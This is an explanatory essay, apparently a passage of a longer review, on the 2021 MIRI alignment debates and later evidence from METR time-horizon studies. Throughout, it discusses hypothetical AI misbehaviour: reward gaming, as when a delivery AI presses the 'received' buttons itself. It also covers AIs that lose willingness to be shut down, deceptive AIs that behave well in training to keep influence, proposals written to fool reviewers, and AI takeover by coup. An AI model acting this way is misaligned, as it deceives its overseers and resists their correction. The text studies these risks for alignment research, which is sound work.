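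Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the first critical try in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they compare superintelligence to a space probe. In his review of the book, Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because of conditions its engineers hadn't fully anticipated. The engineers could only approximate a Mars landing in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares consider superintelligence a harder problem, partly because the lander's engineers at least had precise engineering to rely on.

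### Capabilities that generalize further than alignment

Item 21 gives a reason why an AI's abilities might still work outside training when its alignment doesn't, a subject Yudkowsky had already discussed with Rohin Shah in November 2021. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely happens to fit the training examples, because that goal causes no errors during training.

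Suppose developers train an AI to organize deliveries and reward it whenever a customer presses a button marked "received". The AI's goal might become getting parcels delivered or getting the button pressed. Both goals lead to the same actions in training, so they earn the same reward. By contrast, a mistake about which roads are open reduces deliveries, and therefore reward, until training removes it. Later the AI becomes able to press the buttons itself. Its information about the roads is as accurate as before, but if its goal is to get the buttons pressed, it no longer has a reason to deliver parcels.

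The developers could add training examples with broken buttons, which would distinguish between those two goals. They would have to do the same for every other pair of goals that might later lead to different actions, including pairs they haven't thought of.

Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Evolution selected only for reproduction, but it produced people who can land on the moon and who use contraception. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the subject, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side assumes. In the delivery example, if people keep watching the AI after it learns to press buttons, they can correct its goal. If it works alone, it learns only from the world, which corrects its beliefs about roads but not its goal.

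This argument requires more than the conservation claim. Under that claim, selection for outcomes has to happen somewhere, but people could do much of it, as the overseer does in MONA. Item 21 rests on the assumption that the selection happens inside the AI and serves the AI's own goal. Item 22 adds the claim that one simple structure underlies ability in all subjects. If a large set of narrow systems and their human operators together achieved a hard goal, this would fit the conservation claim but count against item 22.

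### Soares's "sharp left turn"

Nate Soares developed this part of the list in a post from the same year, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some team will eventually have an AI whose abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same moment. He thinks this could happen without the AI redesigning itself, just as people outdid every other animal without being able to rewrite their own brains.

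In his example, an imaginary company called OpenMind trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue the objectives their operators describe, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, what the AIs learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works, but their willingness to be shut down disappears, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

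Soares explains the difference with the image of a well that AIs slide into. Many kinds of training lead into the well because they teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. But what the AI optimizes for is a "free parameter" of the well, and nothing pulls that parameter toward what people want.

He also reuses Yudkowsky's test of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, with the added condition that the AI then does nothing else. Copying the cells proves that the AI is capable. Making strawberries rather than something else proves that people can direct it, and stopping afterward suggests that it is corrigible.

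Soares raises the objection that his view can't be refuted. He answers that he is saying in advance what he won't count as evidence against it, such as language models that do well on moral questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels beforehand and hopes to recognize them when he sees them. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. His view still has the problem that Ngo saw in Yudkowsky's theory, which offered few predictions that anyone could check early.

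In his September 2021 notes, Soares had argued that an effective plan is frightening whatever produced it, even if no agent is behind it. The 2022 post instead attributes the danger to a machine with its own objective.

### From consequentialism to "wanting"

By late 2023 many people had used ChatGPT and similar language models, which didn't seem to want much. Some asked when those who had expected AI agents would admit their mistake. Soares, posting as So8res, replied on November 24 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that these models were also bad at long projects, such as new large-scale engineering, and that this was connected to their not wanting much. By "wants", he meant that an AI keeps returning to a target whatever obstacles it meets. A good chess program wants to win in this sense, because it wins however its opponent plays.

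Soares called the point almost tautological, and he had said much the same about effective plans in 2021. He wrote that imagining an AI that succeeds at long projects without having more wants is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He also made a claim that is far from tautological. He said an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that by default answering questions would not be the main one.

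Commenters on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* focused on the gap between these claims. Suppose a language model can generate a plan to achieve any goal that someone types in, despite obstacles, and a program carries out the plan. The whole system wants things in Soares's sense. But a person chooses the goal and can change it, so the system doesn't want things in the way that would set it against its operators. One of Soares's defenders agreed that such a system would be very safe but said that it still counted as wanting things, which preserves the correlation in the post's title but gives up much of the reason to worry about it.

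The third chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about wanting. On the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that if people make an AI capable enough to do very impressive work, it will usually come to want things as well. They mean that it will behave as though it wants things, anticipating obstacles and steering toward certain outcomes, not that it will have human feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reads the chapter to mean that we can reason about AI as if it had desires, even though it has none.

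Wanting, defined this way, is very close to what Yudkowsky called consequentialism in 2021. His paperclip-making time machine would want paperclips. But he had told Ngo that the danger lay in the structure of planning, and warned him against locating it in whether a planner cares about the real world. General readers will find "wanting" easier to follow, but the term is also more likely to suggest an AI with drives of its own.

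The arguments in the next two chapters require an AI of that kind. The website's *Resources for Chapter 4* introduces the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and raises the question of why an AI trained to be helpful would want the wrong things. The fifth, according to *Resources for Chapter 5*, discusses what motive an AI would have for wiping people out. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when AIs that don't care about them use the world's resources for their own ends. A system that pursues whatever target its user types in has no ends of its own, so the case against it would have to be about careless or malicious users, or about anything besides obedience that its training might have instilled.

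The book also draws on OpenAI's o1, a model that didn't exist in 2021. The blogger cipher's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review Part 2* describes a passage about o1 hacking a computer system. The episode may well show an AI pursuing a target despite obstacles, as the third chapter predicts. But o1 had been prompted to hack the system, so the episode gives little support to the fourth chapter's claim that AIs will end up with goals nobody gave them.

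## How did researchers at other organizations respond?

In November 2021 Rohin Shah of DeepMind asked Yudkowsky why an AI would end up with goals that nobody wanted it to have. Shah had accepted most of what Yudkowsky told Ngo about planning but was still fairly optimistic. Paul Christiano and several of Shah's colleagues at DeepMind took similar positions in 2022. They mostly agreed with MIRI that a very powerful AI would plan and that nobody had a reliable way to control it, but disagreed with it about how likely this was to end in disaster and how much people could learn beforehand.

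### Shah's summary of the debate

Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, sent Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of their debate on November 6. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* starts from that draft and records the argument that followed over several sessions. Shah repeats the argument that a pivotal act requires outcome-directed planning, and connects it to training. If developers keep selecting AIs for impressive results, he writes, they will eventually get one that plans this way. But the selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and survival and power are useful for most aims.

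Yudkowsky asked for several changes. He objected again to the phrase "main argument", and Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022) uses "His argument in this dialogue" instead. Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky preferred to say they should expect one "by default", because he did not want to rule out other kinds of solution.

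In his draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky had called it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible. He argued that an AI that does such research is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, however narrowly the AI goes about it. Shah answered that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance. Ngo asked Shah to drop the word "narrow". Ngo had meant any system without world-destroying intelligence and agency, and such a system could still be general, as people are.

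In a comment on the debate, Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will end up building AIs that produce such plans. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, for three reasons. He thought that many imperfect safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes deadly. He argued that the planning is dangerous only if its goal is bad, and that getting a good enough goal might not take much effort. He also expected people to coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest projects.

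The first reason implies that a safeguard only has to keep an AI from becoming deadly until it can carry out a pivotal act. On an illustrative scale of ability, a pivotal act might take 60, and an AI without safeguards might become deadly at 50. If the AI has to explain its plans to people before they act on them, it might become deadly only at 70. The safeguard would still fail against a much stronger AI, but by then the weaker one could have carried out the pivotal act. Yudkowsky had treated most of Ngo's proposals as failures because they don't remove the danger, whereas Shah only needed them to delay it long enough. Neither of them could say where the two levels lie.

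### What the plans aim at

Shah tried to find out whether MIRI thought corrigibility was impossible for any good planner. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with enhanced intelligence, could write a plan to help an alien civilization improve its world while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky answered similarly about the Babyeaters, a fictional species that eats its babies. He said he knew what it would mean to help them corrigibly and could do it for a large enough payment, but otherwise wouldn't want to because he would rather they stopped.

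Shah took this to mean that the danger depends on the motives of whatever writes the plan. Soares granted that a powerful optimizer that only produced plans for corrigibly reaching a given goal would mostly solve the problem, but said the hard part is aiming such an optimizer at anything in the first place. Shah then realized he had misunderstood an earlier remark. He had heard "the plan itself is dangerous" as a claim about every plan for building nanosystems, whoever wrote it. He now took Yudkowsky to mean that having people read the plan adds no safety, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan they find convincing.

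The argument about planning cannot establish the danger without another argument about motives. Soares and Yudkowsky both accepted that a mind with the right motives could write a good plan, which narrows the claim in Soares's September notes.

They also discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a formal version of Stuart Russell's proposal for an AI that is uncertain about what people want. Shah agreed that such an AI would eventually stop accepting correction. He brought up CIRL to show that an AI can maximize expected utility and still ask people useful questions, avoid irreversible actions and wait for more information. Ngo replied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, does much the same when it scouts before committing itself. AlphaStar is uncertain about how to win, and nobody would call it aligned because it scouts.

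Ngo added that Yudkowsky had argued in September that CIRL and most other proposals only move the problematic consequentialism to a less visible place. Ngo said he had not contested this because he mostly agreed, and Yudkowsky endorsed the comment. The argument is very close to the conservation claim, and Shah didn't dispute it either. He said he wanted to aim consequentialism at good ends and had never planned to get rid of it.

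Shah kept asking why a capable AI would aim at bad outcomes. On November 13, Yudkowsky described how a program like MuZero, trained on reality instead of video games, would remove people who were in its way, just as it would stomp on an enemy in Super Mario. Shah agreed that it would if its goal was misaligned, but he was asking how it would come to have that goal. He complained that he often got circular answers, which assumed a misaligned goal and then showed that a capable AI would kill people to achieve it.

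Yudkowsky replied later in writing because he was unhappy that the conversation had stopped with a major question unanswered. His two reasons were the comparison with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want other things, and the systematic errors in human feedback. For example, readers might give an 8 to an honest report that is worth 8 to them, and a 9 to a misleading one that is worth only 2 because it reads so well. An AI that has learned exactly how people rate reports will write the misleading one. More accurate learning won't help, because the AI has already learned its objective correctly.

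Shah had already raised two points against this. A very capable AI would know human concepts from its earlier training, so gradient descent might connect its motives to the right concepts. People could also use other AIs to help them judge its work with fewer errors. Shah presented these as reasons for hope rather than a method, and he wasn't confident either way about whether the outcome would be safe.

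Yudkowsky had stressed how far a pivotal act lies from any situation in which people can safely train an AI. Shah responded with Yudkowsky's own example of the cars, saying that Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must drive red ones badly. If a skill can carry over to cases outside the training, perhaps a good aim can too. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the optimization to carry over and the corrigibility to fail, and referred Shah to the laser analogy. But that analogy is about a planner whose aim conflicts with its operators' wishes, so it doesn't explain why the aim should be wrong. Yudkowsky's two written reasons explain more, though they show only that nobody knows how to ensure a good aim, not that a bad one is nearly certain.

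### Learning from weaker systems

Yudkowsky's confidence puzzled Shah more than any single argument did. Shah usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky named, but he did not agree that people would almost certainly die without a solution. He mentioned an uncharitable explanation, which he did not believe, that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the worst wherever they lack a firm argument for safety.

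Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets. He said the forces inside a rocket are so large compared with the strength of its materials that it will explode unless engineers control everything, though people imagine that something special has to go wrong. When engineers are wrong about a rocket, he said, they don't find that it came back with fewer scratches than they expected. He also compared his critics to first-time founders who will become pessimists once their company fails, but said that in this case the failure would kill everyone.

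The rocket comparison is a good reason to expect first designs to fail. But engineers also test engines on the ground and learn from unmanned launches that blow up, so its implications for AI depend on how much people can test before a failure would be fatal. Shah suggested that this might be the crux. He accepted that people die if they fail to align the first superintelligence they can't control, but he mostly rejected the claim that people can learn almost nothing about that situation from work on weaker systems. Yudkowsky denied that people learn nothing from early failures. He said the researchers who met at Dartmouth in the 1950s, hoping for major progress on AI in one summer, learned that the problem was harder than they thought, but they didn't learn from their failure how to build AGI a year later.

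Christiano made the same distinction seven months later. He led the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, according to his interview with Filan (2021). In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied to "AGI Ruin" with a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument.

The agreements show that he took the risk seriously. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expected AI to become far more capable than people, with little time between weak and very strong systems. In 2019 he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID made him less confident. He also agreed that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so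 ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

Christiano accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that people must succeed on the first critical try, and that they can't learn from experiments before it. He accepted only the first. He argued that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding neural networks that they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer. He thought that because nothing forces people to fix alignment problems, the challenge is much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

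One of Christiano's reasons to expect useful warnings is that training constantly rewards AIs for doing impressive things, which selects against an AI that hides how much it can do. Before anyone has an AI that can invent nanotechnology, people should therefore have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This selection doesn't work against an AI that hides its motives. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of ability, AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training to keep their influence, and such an AI would have no reason to do poor work.

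Yudkowsky had argued that an AI that deliberately looks aligned would prevent people from noticing other problems. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception itself before it becomes dangerous. Failing to solve it would be fatal, he said, but researchers who solved it could go on to study the other problems. Those problems therefore need not stay hidden until the critical try, as long as people can deliberately create deceptive AIs while the AIs are still weak.

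He also disputed that training has to make a large jump from weak, safe AIs to strong, dangerous ones. He expected developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually became more capable. He thought evolution was a poor analogy because nobody was steering it, and he preferred to compare training to animal breeding. If the smartest friendly people of each generation carefully bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he thought the process might keep working until humans were far more capable than they are now.

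Soares took up this question in July 2022 in a post on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. He reviewed several research proposals, including a deliberately simplified version of the view he associated with Ngo and Shah. He often objected that a plan either relied on an AI's good behavior surviving the sharp left turn or dealt with some other problem. Supervising the AI closely beforehand won't be enough if such a turn comes, but developers can keep correcting it if its abilities improve as gradually as Christiano expected. Soares's reply therefore depends on the case for a sudden turn, which his critics had already rejected.

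Shah still takes roughly the position he took in 2021. He now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expected people to see problems coming. He accepts that there is some risk when AIs first become able to take over, because they might behave differently in that new situation. But he thinks people can already use trial and error to work on the underlying difficulties, such as supervising systems more capable than themselves. Wiblin pressed him on why people should infer much about superhuman models from success with current ones.

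### AI that helps with alignment research

Yudkowsky suspected that proposals for AI assistance sound good only because they stay abstract. He thought an optimist imagines the AI supplying recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He challenged Shah to describe something specific.

Shah gave three examples of work he thought an AI might do with great knowledge of how networks relate to human concepts, but without being very general or very consequentialist. It could name the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as a readable computer program, or search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, so that developers could train that behavior away.

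Yudkowsky agreed that these examples were concrete, but he had always expected people to try such things and didn't think they would be enough. He said better tools for reading a network might provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, without providing any way to stop it from planning this. Shah pointed out that his third example does change the system. Yudkowsky had many such ideas himself and estimated that about 5% work, so testing 60 would yield three, which he didn't think would save anyone. Shah concluded that their real disagreement was about how difficult alignment is, not about AI assistance. Soares hesitated to accept this because he wasn't convinced that Shah had understood which problems worried Yudkowsky.

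Christiano was more hopeful about assistance from AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he predicts that AIs will generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest improvements well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to greatly speed up alignment research too. He also expects the first very powerful systems to learn many abilities on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large projects that at first involve many people. An AI that helped develop nanotechnology this way would not have to work out the whole project alone.

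This assumes that people can tell good research from bad. Yudkowsky had written that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. Christiano answered that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals, of which five are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About four good proposals and one bad one would pass two independent reviews, so the reviewers would find most of the good ideas without having to think of any themselves.

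If the AI instead writes proposals to win approval, and each bad one has a 90% chance of passing each review, about 77 bad proposals remain alongside the four good ones. Christiano knew this danger well. His center's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows, includes cases where an AI tampers with sensors in ways people couldn't recognize however long they studied its plan. His general claim about research is therefore more convincing for AIs that make honest mistakes than for ones trying to deceive their reviewers.

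OpenAI made AI assistance its official plan in August 2022. In *Our approach to alignment research*, the company proposed to train AIs with human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate difficult work, and finally train them to do alignment research themselves. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, defended the plan that December. He thought people only needed a system aligned enough and good enough at research to help align its successor, rather than a solution for every future AI. Like Christiano, he relied on evaluation being easier than generation.

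OpenAI also conceded in its post that the least capable AI that can help substantially with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it is not aligned, in which case people would get little help from it. This is Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg problem. The company was betting that useful help would come first, as Ngo had hoped. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after disagreements with its leaders about priorities, but he then worked on automated alignment research at Anthropic, so he had evidently not given up on the approach.

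Evan Hubinger had made a different case in November 2021 for solving alignment with existing machine learning methods. He worked at MIRI, so there was disagreement within MIRI too. He suggested training an AI to imitate a group of people answering a question, where each person can pass parts of the question to others, who can pass on smaller parts in turn. If each person asks three others and this continues for five levels below the first person, the answer draws on 364 people.

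Hubinger wanted the AI to be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its present answer, not later effects. A deceptive AI has to look ahead, because it behaves well now to get something later. Developers would examine the network throughout training to check that it remained myopic, which Hubinger thought might be easier than catching an AI that was already hiding its aims. The planning would come from the people the AI imitates. This is consistent with the conservation claim, and imitation would supply human motives along with the planning. But imitating hundreds of people accurately may require a capable planner inside the network, and Yudkowsky doubted that imitation alone would lead to powerful AI.

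In November 2025 Hubinger, who had since moved to Anthropic, still called alignment a hard and unsolved problem. He was encouraged by how well current models behave, but he thought researchers had not yet faced the hardest parts, such as supervising an AI smarter than they are.

Shah put a related proposal to Yudkowsky in their last session. Two copies of an AI would debate a question, and a human judge would reward the more convincing one. The copies would start with mathematics and facts, and might eventually debate the next step in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky said he flatly disbelieved the whole scheme. He didn't think models trained only on text would learn to design important new things before a different kind of AI ended the world.

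Yudkowsky referred to these models as GPT-5, almost four years before OpenAI released a model with that name. He argued that a network would have to do something like science internally to predict what scientists write, and that this means directing its own thinking toward goals. Shah agreed that such an AI would do this, but asked why people, who also direct their thinking when they do science, don't take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that most of them aren't smart enough to have the option. Shah's point was that a mind can have prediction as a temporary goal while mainly wanting other things, so the question is again what it mainly wants.

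### Christiano's earlier debate with MIRI

Christiano had discussed these issues with MIRI years before, in connection with what he called *act-based* systems, which consider what action their overseers would want now and leave long-term choices to them. As Christiano restated it, MIRI's objection was that hard problems require something like consequentialism. The objection also applies to a system that only predicts people, because predicting an intelligent agent is itself a hard problem. If developers don't build the consequentialism in deliberately, it will still arise somewhere in the model during training, and they will understand it even less.

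Christiano thought this argument was mostly right but disagreed about what researchers should do as a result. He understood Yudkowsky to expect the most serious difficulties to come from new techniques and to want to prepare for those. Christiano wanted to solve alignment for existing techniques first, because researchers had concrete models of them and because this work would matter most if AGI came soon. An AI that defers to people could also start with mistaken ideas about decision-making and let people correct them later, while an AI that acts on its own goals might preserve its mistakes.

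So Christiano had accepted a version of the conservation claim well before the 2021 conversations, and it hadn't made him as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In 2022 he still called Yudkowsky's reasoning about "the deep nature of consequentialism" too sloppy to support his conclusions. He also thought that MIRI's failure to find a mathematical formula for corrigibility was weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

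### The DeepMind survey

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna and other members of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people rated their agreement with each of Yudkowsky's 43 items and added anonymous comments. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. The table gives the items closest to the 2021 debate. The middle column shows whether the team listed each item among those with the most agreement, disagreement or controversy.

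| Item in "AGI Ruin" | Team's response | Comments from individual respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Building only very weak AI is not enough. | Controversial | Narrow AI could help people cooperate; another respondent agreed that it wouldn't end the period of danger. |
| 6. Somebody must perform a pivotal act. | Most disagreement | The danger has to end, but people could end it without a sudden act by a small group. |
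| 7. No weak AI can perform a pivotal act. | Controversial | True of a single decisive act; there may be engineering solutions without very general AI. |
| 8. Abilities carry over to problems people don't want solved. | Most agreement | True if narrow AI is not enough. |
| 9. The builders must run an AI that could kill everyone. | Controversial | People with the help of narrow AI could avoid this. |
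| 21. Capabilities generalize further than alignment. | Controversial | True by default, but people manage to generalize alignment, so AGI might too. |
| 22. Intelligence has a simple core and alignment has none. | Controversial | "Help this agent" seems fairly simple. |
| 23. Corrigibility is contrary to consequentialist reasoning. | Most agreement | True, but AI doesn't have to become purely consequentialist. |
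| 24. People confuse corrigible AI with AI that pursues the good by itself, and neither approach is workable. | Most disagreement | Few researchers confuse the two, and the difficulties of corrigible AI may be surmountable. |
| 30. People can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. | Controversial | Checking is easier than producing. |

The team's answers on corrigibility are the clearest example of it accepting Yudkowsky's premise but rejecting his conclusion. If corrigibility conflicts with consequentialism, researchers could either give up hope of corrigibility or build AI that is less consequentialist. The team preferred the second option and listed techniques it might investigate, such as giving feedback on how an AI reasons instead of on its results. It said one crux was whether consequentialism is "a powerful attractor", meaning that training tends toward it even when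 developers try to avoid it.

One respondent asked why anyone would count on good behavior carrying over from safe training to dangerous use instead of training the AI directly for the dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky had already answered this when he told Shah that the first bad output in those conditions would kill the people who have to label it. The respondent's idea works only if dangerous conditions arrive gradually, so that people survive the early failures.

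The survey is weak evidence about the wider field. It covers eight members of one team at a company that is trying to build AGI, so one changed answer would shift the share who agree by 12.5 percentage points. Some respondents rated Yudkowsky's original wording and others rated short summaries of it. The published ratings are sorted from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't track one person's views across items. The team also regretted asking for only one score, because people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the risk.

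In a later review of the post, Krakovna thought the results probably still held for the team, or that the team's views had shifted somewhat toward disagreement with Yudkowsky. She found the best language models surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability. They also seemed to be getting useful for alignment research a little faster than getting good at deception, though she warned that this could change. The research she mentions dates from about 2023, before companies trained models heavily to carry out long tasks. She had hoped other groups would repeat the survey, but as far as she knew, none had.

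### What the participants still considered open

MIRI ended the series with a public question session on March 2, 2022, with Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Christiano. By then, Shah had listed topics that he and Yudkowsky had not settled. He asked why an AI's optimization would carry over to new situations when its values don't, and wanted a concrete case of this happening to an AI trained on human judgments. Soares also wanted a concrete story of how a laboratory that thinks it is building a "mere predictor" ends up with a dangerous planner, without a mysterious moment when the system wakes up.

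After MIRI published the log, Shah discussed the debate proposal further with Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger. Byrnes worried that an AI trying to win a debate would hack the judge. Shah thought it might be trying only in the weaker sense that people do, since people who want to win an argument don't usually take over the world to do so. Bensinger replied that the two senses lie on one continuum, and that an AI further along it considers more strategies and searches them more efficiently. Shah agreed, but saw no reason why a system would have to be at the far end to reduce the risk substantially. Another commenter objected that people try in the weaker sense and can't perform a pivotal act.

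Shah thought a 50% chance of catastrophe under his scheme was plausible, and said his own estimate might be 30% but was very unstable. Byrnes put the chance that debate training would produce destructive motives above 50%. Shah remarked that they didn't disagree that much.

Ngo wrote in his closing comment that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about the difficulty of coordination. He found Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible, but not strong enough to support his conclusions. He doubted that more debate would help and suggested that people try to derive those conclusions for themselves. Ngo was more critical when commenting on Christiano's post in June, writing that if Yudkowsky understood consequentialism well enough to justify his confidence, he would not have found it so hard to explain.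 He advised people who share Yudkowsky's intuitions to build toy models or break the concept into parts.

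## What have later AI systems shown about the dispute?

About an hour into their first session, Ngo suggested that he and Yudkowsky compare their predictions for what AI would do over the next few years. They went back to discussing how minds work, but each made predictions in passing, and AI has changed enough since 2021 to test some of those predictions.

### The predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky suspected that training ever larger versions of GPT-3, which he called "Stack More Layers", would not by itself produce a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. He also expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up, though he held this view less firmly than some of his others. In the same log, he and Ngo discussed Ngo's expectations that AI could reason well without being very agentic and that it might lose track of long tasks.

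| Prediction | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling GPT-3's approach alone won't produce AGI (Yudkowsky) | Networks that only predict text stall on hard problems until developers add something else | A network that has only learned to predict text can do a good scientist's whole job |
| Less than five years from human-level to world-ending AI (Yudkowsky) | AI greatly speeds up its own development soon after reaching human level | People use human-level AI for more than five years, and turning it up doesn't make it able to destroy the world |
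| Strong reasoning without comparable agency (Ngo) | AI surpasses experts at science and rarely pursues anything people didn't ask for | AI that has only learned to answer questions turns out to be good at pursuing goals too |
| Coherence that fades over long tasks (Ngo) | AI that can do a day's work fails at a month's | AI trained only on short tasks does well on long ones |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's first prediction, because nobody reached that level by scaling text prediction alone. Since 2024, companies have also trained language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this training with the gains in coding and mathematics. That somewhat favors Yudkowsky, since developers did need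 more than scaled text prediction. But they applied the new training to the same general kind of network, whereas he had contrasted GPT-3 with more complicated designs such as MuZero. Users can also make the new models reason for longer, a setting GPT-3 lacked.

Ngo told Yudkowsky that he would be "significantly less optimistic" if language models had needed to learn to act in complex environments before they could reason. GPT-3 could already reason a little without learning to act in such environments. But today's strongest reasoning models are trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they provide less of the reassurance that Ngo took from GPT-3.

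The five-year prediction is still open. Yudkowsky didn't say which system would mark the start of the five years. They end in March 2028 if they began with GPT-4 in March 2023, and in 2031 if they began with the agents of 2026. The best evidence so far about the pace of AI progress comes from an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

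Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations and now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her and takes the finding as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without human help. If progress stays twice as fast, developers will make five years' worth of progress in two and a half. But METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Faster progress on such tasks also doesn't show that AI is able to destroy the world.

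### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR gives an AI more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and runs it six times on each. It then fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

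Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the AI should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and k is 1, the AI completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

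This doesn't show that Ngo was wrong about an agent that loses track of its goal, because the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. An AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that it can stick to a goal for 16 hours. Ngo's prediction also covered only AI with no training on long tasks, and companies now reward AI for succeeding at them because customers want it.

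METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Carl Shulman had pointed out in 2021 that small gains in reliability at each step add up over a long task. Adapting to mistakes is closer to what Soares meant by an effective plan, since it resembles the courier's detours. So AI has become more outcome-directed as it has improved at long tasks, as Soares and Yudkowsky expected. But METR chooses the outcome in these tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it was not assessing the model's alignment.

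The trend is also less regular than a single doubling time implies. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. So although both are tenfold increases, an AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

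*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR measurements, with longer and more open-ended tasks added. Beth Barnes, who doubted in 2021 that answering questions and influencing the world were such different skills, is a co-author. Newsroom America reports that growth on some abilities was still exponential but that AI did worse when a task required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

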